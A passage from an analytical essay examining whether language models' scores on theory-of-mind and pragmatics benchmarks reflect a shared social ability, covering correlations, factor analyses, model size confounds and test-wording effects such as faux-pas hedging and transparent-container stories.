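Suppose that every pair of datasets correlates at ρ and that all scores have variance 1. The covariance between an average of *m* datasets and an average of *n* others is then also ρ. The variance of the first average is (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) ÷ *m*, because each dataset contributes its own variance and a covariance of ρ with each of the others. The correlation between the two averages is therefore

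*r* = ρ ÷ √[((1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) ÷ *m*) × ((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*)]

If the correlation between individual datasets (ρ) were only 0.10, the averages of 22 and 16 datasets would correlate at 0.67, almost exactly the 0.68 that Tsvilodub and colleagues found. Yet a model's score on one dataset would predict just 1 per cent of the variation in its score on another. In people, the Eyes test and the Strange Stories correlate at 0.089 on average. If 38 tests were all that weakly related, the averages of 22 and 16 of them would still correlate at about 0.65. So the 0.68 does not show that social skills are more closely related in language models than in people.

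The same 0.68 correlation between averages is also compatible with much stronger links between individual datasets. If datasets correlated at 0.5 within each domain and at 0.36 across the two, the averages would again correlate at 0.68. A model's score on one dataset would then be a fairly good guide to its score on another, but theory of mind and pragmatics would be partly separate abilities. The true correlation between datasets is probably above 0.10, since larger models did better across both domains, but we can't tell how far above from the correlation between averages.

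Averaging also affects the third prediction. If every pair of datasets correlated at 0.10, the pragmatics average would correlate at 0.67 with the average of the 22 theory-of-mind datasets, but at only 0.34 with the average of the two language datasets. Theory of mind would be the better predictor even if the social tests were no more related to each other than to the language tests. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of social and non-social datasets.

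### Hard tests and different strengths

Reports on benchmarks often describe models as having an uneven profile, with high scores on some social tests and low scores on others. This can mean two things, and only one of them counts against a single factor. In the first invented example, all the models find the same tests hard:

| Model | False belief | Faux pas | Intention | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
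| A | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 |

In the second, the models have different strengths:

| Model | False belief | Faux pas | Intention | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 80 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

In both tables, the models average 80 on false belief, 60 on faux pas and 70 on intention. In the first table, every pair of tests correlates perfectly, so one test is enough to rank the models on all three. In the second, every pair correlates at −0.5. All the models there have the same overall average, but a different model scores highest on each test, so the overall average would not help someone choose a model to interpret awkward remarks.

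If every model loses the same number of points on a test, the test's correlation with other tests does not change. The difficulty of the faux pas test in the first table is therefore not evidence of a separate skill. Real scores usually lie between these extremes. Even if a single factor underlies all the tests, each score also reflects something specific to its test and some measurement error, so a few models will rank differently from one test to another. These changes suggest separate skills only if there are more of them than measurement error would explain.

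Tsvilodub and colleagues also labelled each theory-of-mind dataset with the ATOMS categories it involves, such as beliefs, emotions or percepts, and fitted 128 regressions to predict accuracy, one for every combination of the seven categories. The regression with no categories predicted accuracy worst. The best included intentions, desires, emotions, percepts and non-literal communication, and percepts seemed to help most.

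This is not evidence for separate skills, because the regression estimated a single effect for each category, shared by all the models. It could show that percept datasets differ in difficulty from the rest, as in the first table, but not that they are harder for Llama models than for Qwen models. Some of the effect may also come from the format of one benchmark, since seven of the ten datasets labelled with percepts belong to OpenToM, a set of stories about moved objects.

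### Scores on single tasks

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 tasks and scored each task separately. It used 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, and asked each one five times with the options in different orders so that a preference for option A would not distort the results. Average accuracy ranged from about 45–55 per cent for the Llama-2 models of 2023 to more than 80 per cent for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max.

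Much of the unevenness was common to the models. Most scores on emotion, desire and non-literal communication were between 80 and 95 per cent. On percept tasks, such as visual perspective-taking, the median was about 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four options. Nearly all the models scored this low, which shows that the tasks are hard for them. But with so little variation to compare with other tests, the scores are little evidence of whether perspective-taking is a separate skill.

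Some tasks in the same category also differed greatly in difficulty. Models averaged about 95 per cent on a task about one person having several desires, but only about 60 per cent on the "yummy-yucky" task, which tests the understanding that people can like different things. Mixtral-8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral, scored nearly 100 per cent on the first task but about 65 on the second. Llama-2-7B scored below 20 on the second. Accuracy on belief tasks was about 15 points lower for second-order stories than for first-order ones. GPT-5.1 scored 96 per cent on recognising hidden emotions but 62 on the see-know task, which concerns whether someone who has not seen something can know about it.

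The gap between the two desire tasks shows that an average score for "desire" can hide large differences between tasks. It does not show that models have different strengths, because a single factor could produce the same scores if the yummy-yucky task separated strong models from weak ones more sharply than the other task did. To rule that out, we would need cases in which one model beats another on one desire task and loses to it on the other.

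We can look for such reversals in Chen and colleagues' results for *ToMBench*. This table gives the accuracy of six of their ten models on the English questions, with each model's rank among the six in brackets.

| Model | False belief | Faux pas | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 88.2% (1) | 75.0% (1) | 84.7% (1) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 62.3% (2) | 67.0% (3) | 61.0% (3) |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 58.7% (3) | 69.5% (2) | 58.9% (4) |
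| Mistral-7B | 46.7% (4) | 66.8% (4) | 52.2% (5) |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat | 42.8% (5) | 58.4% (5) | 49.6% (6) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.8% (6) | 54.1% (6) | 64.1% (2) |

The models rank in almost the same order on faux pas as on false belief. GPT-3.5 and Qwen swap places, but they are only 2.5 points apart on the 560 faux pas questions, a gap that could easily be chance. The order on intention is also similar, except that Mixtral rises from last to second.

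Mixtral may be relatively good at questions about intentions, but less so than its English scores suggest. The intention score gives equal weight to four parts, although two have only 20 questions each. On one of these, about predicting people's actions, Mixtral got 85 per cent, level with GPT-4-1106. On the largest part, which has 260 questions, it ranked sixth of the ten models. In the Chinese version of the benchmark, it still ranked higher on intention (fifth) than on faux pas (seventh) or false belief (eighth).

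Across all ten models, the rank correlation, which is the correlation between the models' places in two rankings, is 0.82 between false belief and faux pas, 0.71 between faux pas and intention, and 0.58 between false belief and intention. These figures are high by the standards of human studies, but they depend heavily on which models are included. The correlation between false belief and intention rises to 0.89 without Mixtral and falls to 0.17 without the two versions of GPT-4, which did best on nearly everything. With only ten models, we can't tell which of these figures is closest to the true correlation.

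The comparison also depends on how the researchers score the tests. Chen and colleagues ran a stricter version in which a model passes a story only if it answers every question about it correctly. GPT-4-1106 then passed 53 per cent of the English false-belief stories and Qwen 7 per cent, while the other four models in the paper's table passed at most 2 per cent. On faux pas stories, GPT-4 passed 34.3 per cent and Qwen 33.6 per cent, so its lead fell from 46 points to 0.7. The models could really have different strengths, or the strict faux pas test may be poor at separating models. Even the human participants, who took it in Chinese, passed only 47 per cent of the stories.

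The *ToMBench* models date from 2023. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CoMMET*, tested seven more recent ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their stories unfold over several turns, and models answer in their own words. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judges the answers, and a story counts as correct only if all of its answers are. Three of the categories are close to the skills compared above:

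| Model | Belief | Intention | Non-literal communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.1% | 90.5% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 76.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.3% | 42.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 66.7% | 85.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.7% | 52.4% | 78.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.3% | 38.1% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55.2% | 33.3% | 38.1% |

The two Llama models came last in all three categories. Among the others, the most striking reversal was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's, which tied for first on non-literal communication but came fifth on intention. Judging from the percentages, there were only 21 intention stories, of which Gemini got 9 right and GPT-4o got 14. When the researchers added illustrations to the same stories, both models got 13 right, so this reversal, like Mixtral's, shrank after a small change to the test.

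*CoMMET* also reports a difficulty that all the models share. They scored between 5 and 57 per cent on stories that combine beliefs and desires, although most scored 100 per cent on desires alone. People scored 25 per cent on the combined stories.

### Rankings that change with the situation

The best evidence that models have different strengths comes from *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversation in which 15 models played characters in 5,702 invented situations. In one, two former colleagues meet for coffee after one has founded a successful company and the other has spent weeks working weekends. Two models each wrote what one of the characters thinks and then says, and at least three people compared the two versions without knowing which models wrote them. The researchers combined the verdicts using Elo, a chess rating system in which beating a strong opponent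 earns more points than beating a weak one.

They then ranked the models separately for different kinds of situation, such as romance, friendship, family and conflict. To check that each ranking was reliable, they split its comparisons into random halves and ranked the models on each half. For seven kinds of situation, the two halves agreed well, but rankings from different kinds of situation agreed only weakly. This is what we would expect if models have different strengths. Measurement error is an unlikely explanation, because it would have made the two halves disagree too.

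However, the rankings for workplace, neighbour and business situations were close to the ranking for conflict situations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the situations, since many of the workplace scenes also involved a conflict.

Judges also commented on what each response did well or badly, and the researchers sorted these comments into 100 criteria. Each model's share of favourable comments varied widely across criteria, and no model was best on all of them. This is weaker evidence than the rankings, because judges chose what to comment on and some criteria may have attracted few comments about a given model.

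The rankings are also limited evidence about separate social skills, because romance and conflict are settings, and each may call for reading beliefs, emotions and hints. A model could rank high in romantic scenes because judges like its warm style, and low in conflicts because they find the same style weak, even if it works out what people think equally well in both. The study is therefore good evidence against relying on one overall ranking of social behaviour, but it does not show whether understanding false beliefs and understanding irony are separate skills.

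### What a factor analysis would need

There appears to be no published factor analysis of separate social tests across a large number of language models. Related methods exist for AI benchmarks in general. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) combines convergent validity with the requirement that tests of the same ability should correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of other abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this requirement to 56 benchmarks. It ranks models on each benchmark, correlates the rankings for every pair of benchmarks, and compares the average correlation between benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same concept with the average between those that are not.

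For social reasoning, this would require several tests of each skill, preferably in different formats. Suppose researchers test false belief and faux pas, each with one multiple-choice test and one open-ended test. If the two false-belief tests correlate more strongly with each other than with either faux pas test, there is something specific to reasoning about false beliefs. If the two multiple-choice tests correlate most strongly, the models may differ mainly in how well they handle multiple-choice questions. The researchers would also need the answers to individual questions to estimate each test's reliability and correct for it.

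Measuring a correlation precisely also requires many independent models. With 48, the 95 per cent margin of error on a correlation of 0.5 is about 0.2 in either direction. Reducing it to 0.1 takes more than 200. Fine-tuned versions of one base model are not independent, because they inherit many of the same strengths and weaknesses. *CogToM*'s 46 tasks form 1,035 pairs, but it tested only 22 models, too few to analyse all the tasks together.

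Some of the work could begin with the results that Tsvilodub and colleagues have released for 48 models on 38 social datasets. The datasets form 703 pairs, of which 231 are within theory of mind, 120 are within pragmatics and 352 combine the two. The average correlation in each group would show whether single tests predict one another or whether the figure of 0.68 comes largely from averaging. If the correlations were as high across the two domains as within them, there would be little reason to treat theory of mind and pragmatics as separate abilities.

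## Is what the tests share social, or general ability and model size?

Scores on almost any two benchmarks correlate across language models, so the 0.68 correlation between theory of mind and pragmatics is not by itself evidence of a social ability. When developers make a model larger, train it on more text and fine-tune it more carefully, its scores on irony, chemistry and programming all rise. In a sample that mixes small and large models, or old and new ones, some models are therefore better than others at nearly everything.

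Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points to two further causes. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, and they work to raise scores on benchmarks they already know. Krakauer compared scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, everyday reasoning, mathematics and programming. All 28 correlations between pairs of benchmarks were positive, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96 with an average of 0.82. To show that social tests share something social, researchers would have to find that scores on those tests correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on benchmarks like these.

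### One large factor, and almost no social tests

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023, including several versions of GPT-3. The average correlation between their 27 tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 82 per cent of the variation in scores. All three correlated with the logarithm of model size, at 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling. The sample was small for this kind of analysis, and the factor model fitted the data poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70 against the usual minimum of 0.90.

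In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The average correlation between their 12 tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation. They note that tests of mental ability in people correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation.

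The general factor is just as prominent in newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten current benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in scores. The benchmarks' loadings on this factor ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science.

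These studies show little about social reasoning because they hardly tested it. Haznitrama and colleagues' ten benchmarks cover areas such as science, mathematics, programming and following instructions. Ilić and Gignac chose tests of four kinds of ability, none of them social. Burnell and colleagues didn't test reasoning about mental states either. Their closest tasks were CivilComments, in which a model judges whether an online comment is toxic, and BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. Both loaded on the reasoning factor, as did mathematics problems.

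Even if ten benchmarks share a strong general factor, a new kind of test may not load on it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a visual puzzle test that required completing a pattern of shapes. Scores on it correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. The same could be true of social tests, so researchers have to include them in the analysis to find out.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports a factor called "Social / Ethical Judgment", but the name is misleading. The study found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, and had language models suggest a name for each factor from the tasks that loaded most strongly on it. The strongest positive loadings on this factor were 0.38 for CivilComments and 0.33 for MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Neither task requires a model to work out what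 someone believes, and a loading of 0.38 means that the factor explains only 14 per cent of the variation in CivilComments scores.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent* that social intelligence is distinct from academic intelligence in language models. Their test, based on real-world social situations, had a relatively low correlation with academic ability. Models often went wrong by choosing answers that were friendly only on the surface. However, the low correlation could also arise because the test mainly measures how strongly fine-tuning has taught a model to sound friendly. To show a social factor, the test would have to correlate with other social tests after controlling for general ability.

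### Holding model size fixed

A partial correlation shows how strongly scores on two tests would correlate among models of the same size. Suppose, with invented figures, that scores on two social tests correlate at 0.68. Their correlations with the logarithm of model size are 0.80 and 0.75. (Researchers use the logarithm because going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters tends to matter about as much as going from 10 billion to 100 billion.) To find the partial correlation, we predict each test score from size, subtract the prediction from the actual score, and correlate what is left.

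If all the variables have variance 1, size accounts for 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 of the 0.68, which leaves a covariance of 0.08. It also accounts for 0.80² = 0.64 of the variance of one test and 0.75² = 0.5625 of the other, which leaves 0.36 and 0.4375. The partial correlation is therefore

(0.68 − 0.60) ÷ √(0.36 × 0.4375) = 0.08 ÷ 0.397 ≈ 0.20

Before correcting for model size, each test seemed to predict 46 per cent of the variation in the other, but among models of the same size it predicts only 4 per cent. With 48 independent models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the partial correlation would run from about −0.09 to 0.46, so researchers could not rule out that size explains the whole connection between the tests.

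The result depends on how strongly test scores correlate with model size. If each test correlated with size at only 0.50, the partial correlation would be 0.57, so most of the original correlation would remain. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not control for size when they calculated the 0.68 correlation. They did in their later regressions, but only by sorting the models into three bands (up to 8 billion, up to 32 billion and up to 72 billion parameters). The lowest band starts at 0.5 billion, a sixteenfold range, so size differences within it could still make theory of mind and pragmatics scores rise together.

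Even an exact control for size would not fully control for general ability. A model released in 2025 usually does better than one with the same number of parameters from 2023, because its developers used more and better training data. Such differences can make scores on two social tests correlate even among models of the same size. Controlling for size can also remove evidence of a social ability. If large models acquire an ability to reason about minds that small ones lack, much of the evidence for it is the difference in scores between large and small models.

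### Separating size, capability and error

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns argues that the general factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems on which earlier models had done worse than the average person. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the tasks shared. Size predicted 47 per cent of the differences between models on that factor.

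Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities model" to keep size, capability and measurement error apart. It has three steps:

1. **Convert the scores.** On a question with two options, guessing earns 50 per cent, and no model can score above 100. If *c* is the score from guessing and *B* is the model's score, both as fractions, the converted score is log[(*B* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *B*)], apart from two constants for each task. On a two-option task, going from 75 to 80 per cent adds 0.41 to the converted score, while going from 90 to 95 adds 0.81. The same five points count for more near the top, where few errors are left to remove.
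2. **Split each converted score into capabilities and error.** The score is a sum of several capabilities, each multiplied by the task's loading on it, plus an error. The error covers whatever is peculiar to the task, such as a confusing answer format.
3. **Let each capability depend on size.** A capability equals a weight times the logarithm of the model's size, plus a remainder. Capabilities can therefore grow with size at different rates, and two models of the same size can differ in capability.

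Kearns used five capabilities, the number suggested by a comparison with random data. Two accounted for 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variation, and a third for 14 per cent. The largest was most strongly linked to simple tasks such as counting objects and reading tables. The third was most strongly linked to tasks that require tracking many changes, such as working out who holds which object after a series of swaps.

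The task list includes one clearly social item, a sarcasm test called Snarks. Web of lies, despite its name, is a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth. Snarks loads strongly on the second capability, as do Ruin names, a test of finding the funniest misspelling of a band or film name, and Causal judgement, a test of predicting what a typical person would say caused an event, often one involving someone's intentions. These three tasks look somewhat social, but logic tasks also load moderately on the second capability, and Kearns describes what the three share as "semantic intuition". The analysis included no tests of false belief or faux pas, so it cannot show whether sarcasm belongs with those or with language tasks in general.

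The results support only part of Kearns's argument about size. Removing size left an average correlation of 0.48, which is still substantial, and shrank the largest dimension in the data by only a fifth. More importantly, when Kearns converted the scores but left size out of the model, the three largest capabilities accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent of the shared variation, almost the same as when size was included. The dominant factor therefore broke up mainly because of the conversion. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, parameter count explained even less of the general factor, about 25 per cent.

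Size is one reason some models do better on nearly everything, along with training data, fine-tuning and other design choices. All of these can cause scores on social tests to correlate, even if models have no specifically social ability.

### How the general factor changes over time

Krakauer collected published benchmark scores for 39 major models released between 2019 and 2025, and divided the models into four periods. The four benchmarks cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming. For each period, he calculated the largest principal component, the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that captures the most variation. The table counts only models with scores on all four benchmarks.

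| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the largest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

On Krakauer's account, the general factor was strongest when every developer was improving models by making them larger, and it weakened when some began to specialise in models that reason at length before answering. This is plausible, but the last figure comes from only four models. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the largest component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. When Krakauer also ran the analysis by adding models one at a time in order of release, the largest component stayed above 90 per cent throughout.

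Release date explains some, but not most, of the correlation between benchmarks. Krakauer estimated the average improvement over time on each of five benchmarks and subtracted it from the scores. This lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variance explained by the largest component from 90 to 77 per cent. Models that scored above the average for their release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others.

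Krakauer also subtracted the largest component itself. Seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative, and the average was −0.24. He takes this as evidence that the general factor hides more specialised abilities, but the subtraction alone would produce an average close to this. The five benchmarks count almost equally in the component, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, with positive remainders on some benchmarks offset by negative ones on others. If the remainders vary equally across benchmarks, their average correlation has to be −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59), are better evidence of specialisation.

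The same problem could affect a study of social reasoning. If researchers measure general ability with an average that includes the social tests, then subtract it from the scores on those tests, they would also remove part of any social factor and could wrongly conclude that none exists. They should estimate general ability mainly from tests that don't involve reasoning about minds.

### Why models are an unusual sample

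Many language models are modified copies of one another, unlike the participants in a study of people. The 4,576 models on the leaderboard that Kearns used share only 64 architectures. Treating the copies as independent makes correlations look more precise than they are, and it gives models that are copied often more influence over the result.

Removing the copies is difficult. Ilić and Gignac treated two models as duplicates if they had the same number of parameters and very similar names. They got similar results with 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, so near-copies probably did not cause their general factor. But their rule would miss models that come from the same original and have different names.

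Shared training data is a separate problem, because even models that were not built from the same original may have learned from the same websites. If those sites include questions and answers from several benchmarks, models that memorised more of the web will score higher on all of them. As Kearns notes, companies may also release only the models that did well in their own tests, so the released models are not a fair sample of everything developers have built.

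The models that matter most for safety are the hardest to study in this way. Only a few companies build frontier models, the most capable ones available, and most do not publish parameter counts, so researchers often cannot hold size fixed. Frontier models also score near the maximum on many older tests, and Krakauer treats a benchmark as unable to separate models once they score above 90 per cent.

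Results from a mixed sample may not apply to these models at all. Combining small and large models can produce a correlation in the same way as combining children and adults. In the invented example above, let *k* be the variance in log size among the models tested, as a fraction of its variance in the full sample. If size affects scores in the same way throughout, the correlation between the two social tests is

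*r* = (0.60*k* + 0.08) ÷ √[(0.64*k* + 0.36) × (0.5625*k* + 0.4375)]

For the full sample, *k* is 1 and the correlation is 0.68. If the models are only half as spread out in log size, *k* is 0.25 and the correlation falls to 0.42. If they are all the same size, *k* is 0 and the correlation is 0.20. One score predicts the other much less well when the models are closer in size, even though the tests and the relation between size and skill are unchanged.

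The correlation could also be higher among frontier models than this suggests. If some companies use much more conversation data than others in fine-tuning, for example, their models might be better at every social skill. A sample of mostly small open models would not show that.

### A test that could decide

To find out whether social tests share something social, researchers need to give many models both social tests and non-social tests that make similar demands. Ordinary mathematics or science benchmarks are a poor comparison. Two social tests might agree more with each other than with a mathematics test only because both involve reading a short story. These are some possible pairs:

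| Social test | Matched non-social test | What both require |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | A photograph that no longer matches the scene | Keeping an outdated version of events apart from the current one |
| Faux pas | A plan that conflicts with a fact mentioned earlier | Connecting two distant details in a story |
| Irony | A sign that is plainly wrong because of a misprint | Noticing that a statement does not fit the facts |
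| Strange Stories | Explaining a physical event | Giving a clear explanation in one's own words |

Psychologists and brain researchers have long used stories about outdated photographs as a control for false-belief stories, and Tsvilodub and colleagues adapted such material for language models.

The researchers would then fit a bifactor model, in which every test loads on a general factor and only the social tests load on a second factor, unrelated to the first:

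social test = *g* × (general factor) + *s* × (social factor) + (a part specific to that test)

non-social test = *g* × (general factor) + (a part specific to that test)

Here *g* and *s* are the test's loadings on the two factors. Suppose every test has a general loading of 0.8 and the social tests also have a social loading of 0.3. Two social tests then correlate at 0.8² + 0.3² = 0.73, while a social and a non-social test correlate at 0.64. With the general factor held fixed, the correlation between the social tests is 0.09 ÷ 0.36, or 0.25. If there is no social factor, *s* is 0 and both kinds of pair correlate at 0.64, which drops to 0 when the general factor is held fixed.

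A social factor of this size would be real but of limited practical use. The average of four social tests would predict 67 per cent of the variation in a fifth social test, but the average of four non-social tests would predict 56 per cent. A high social score would therefore predict an untested social skill mostly because it reflects general ability. Researchers could check this by leaving out one social test at a time and comparing how well the other social tests and an equal number of non-social tests predict it.

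Researchers should test each social skill in more than one format, so that they do not mistake the effect of a shared answer format for a social factor. If only tests of the same skill still correlate after controlling for general ability, the evidence favours separate skills over a broader social factor.

The sample would also need to be large. A remaining correlation of 0.25 could easily be chance with 48 independent models, but not with 200. To account for related models, researchers should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole model families. They should also check that a factor found in some families predicts scores in others, since adding a factor can improve the fit to one set of scores just by fitting noise. They should then repeat the analysis among models with similar general ability, using tests hard enough to distinguish between them.

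None of the factor studies above meets these conditions. Researchers could use the scores from Tsvilodub and colleagues as the social half of the data and give the matched non-social tests to the same open models.

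## When a model passes one test and fails another, does it lack a skill?

A model can fail a social test because it lacks the skill, but also because of the wording of the question, the scoring rule or the way it tends to answer. These other causes can make one skill look like two, or make scores on unrelated skills rise together.

### GPT-4 and the faux pas test

Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B five tests, each in 15 separate chats. GPT-4 outscored people on irony, hinting and the Strange Stories, and matched them on false belief. On faux pas, it scored only about 60 per cent, while people scored about 90. GPT-3.5 scored close to zero on all but one of the faux pas stories. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, was almost perfect on faux pas. At face value, recognising a faux pas looks like a separate skill that LLaMA2-70B had and GPT-4 lacked.

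GPT-4's wrong answers suggest that a model can fail a test without lacking the skill being tested. In one story, Lisa visits Jill's new house and calls the curtains horrible, although Jill has only just put them up. Both GPT models recognised the remark would hurt. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, they usually replied that the story did not give enough information. Only 2 of 349 responses claimed the speaker did know. Only "no" was scored as correct, so "I can't tell" counted as a mistake.

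The researchers considered three explanations. GPT-4 might not infer that Lisa was ignorant, it might rate this as no more likely than the alternatives, or it might rate it as most likely but not give it as a definite answer. To test these explanations, they asked the models whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 answered correctly every time, as the third explanation predicts. GPT-3.5 also improved, but still failed to recognise the faux pas in about 9 per cent of cases.

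"Didn't know" is the right answer for all of these stories, so a model that always assumed ignorance would also get full marks. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one story, Michael, who was awkward and wrote poetry as a boy, meets a former classmate, Amanda, at a school reunion. In the faux pas ending, she tells him she hopes the awkward boy who wrote poetry isn't coming. In another ending, she asks Michael whether he still writes poetry, which implies she recognises him. In the neutral ending, she asks him where the bar is.

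GPT-4's answers changed with the story's ending, as did those of 900 people. It chose "didn't know" more often after the faux pas than after the neutral remark, and "knew" more often after the question about his poetry. It was still more cautious than people, answering that it could not tell in 42 of 90 neutral cases, compared with 28 of 303 for people. LLaMA2-70B also chose "didn't know" more often after a faux pas, but its answers did not differ between the neutral ending and the one that implied knowledge. It reported an offensive remark in every story, even when Amanda had only asked for the bar. Much of its high score on the original test therefore came from a tendency to answer "didn't know" whatever the story implied, and the test had ranked the two models in the wrong order.

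The follow-up shows that GPT-4 could make the inference when asked to judge likelihood, but not that it would make the inference unprompted or act on it.

GPT-4 scored much higher under a different procedure. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, report that it earned 92 per cent of the points on an adult version of the faux pas test in November 2023, close to the 95 per cent that adults earned in an earlier study. They told the model to choose the single most likely answer and to put itself in the characters' shoes. They also scored six questions per story and recorded hedging separately, so GPT-4 lost no points for using words such as "maybe" in 36 per cent of its English answers and 42 per cent of its German ones. The model may also have changed since Strachan and colleagues tested it in April, so we can't tell how much each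 difference contributed.

All of these models date from 2023. No one appears to have published a repeat of the likelihood questions with models from 2025 or 2026. The best newer models do well on related tests, such as the non-literal communication stories in *CoMMET*, but those results do not show whether the models still hedge when a story leaves something unsaid.

### Transparent containers

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could pass false-belief tasks. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) then tested the model on slightly altered stories. In the original, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 99 per cent probability that she believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, the model still gave "chocolate"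 95 per cent. It made the same mistake when Sam could not read, and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

Even this failure depended on the wording. When completing a sentence about what Sam loves eating, the model favoured popcorn over chocolate by 58 per cent to 36. Ullman first reported a failure here too, but later traced it to an extra space between two sentences in the prompt.

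Shapira and colleagues turned these alterations into a set of 183 questions. GPT-4 answered 97.5 per cent of the standard questions about moved objects correctly, but none when the containers were transparent or when the object was moved from the top of one container to the top of another. An older model, text-davinci-002, had scored 67 and 71 per cent on the same two alterations. GPT-4 may have done worse because it had learned more firmly that people usually look where they left things. It is unlikely that it understood transparency less well than the older model. A model that simply named the object's current location would fail the standard stories and pass the altered ones.

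The models may also have been missing one step. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out where models went wrong. The models often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Whether this is a social failure depends on the definition. The inference concerns how things look, but ATOMS, the taxonomy of theory-of-mind abilities, includes the link between seeing and knowing.

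### How reasoning models cope

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, handle most of these changes better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses a new story for each of Ullman's alterations, since the models might have seen the originals in training. The researchers tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude, and ran Claude with its reasoning on and off. All of them passed the standard first-order stories. This table gives their average scores on the altered ones, with two questions per story.

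| Model | Labels and trusted advice (10 questions) | Moved object in plain view (4 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| Claude, reasoning off | 70% | 0% |

In one of the stories that nearly every model got wrong, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves. Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that a reader has to picture the scene to realise that Adu would see the flower at once.

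The story itself may partly explain the failure. In Ullman's version, the character looks around the room, but in the new one Adu only enters, not knowing what happened while he was away. "On the chest" is then a defensible answer to where he will look. The models also did well on a story about a see-through shoe box, so they did not simply fail to understand transparency.

The benefit of reasoning is plausible, but Claude's 30-point gain comes from only ten questions, and the scoring gave partial credit when a model corrected itself. In one question, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes". With its reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box held shoes. It corrected itself when the researchers asked why, and received half marks. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps models find an answer they could already reach, and does not give them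 a new social ability.

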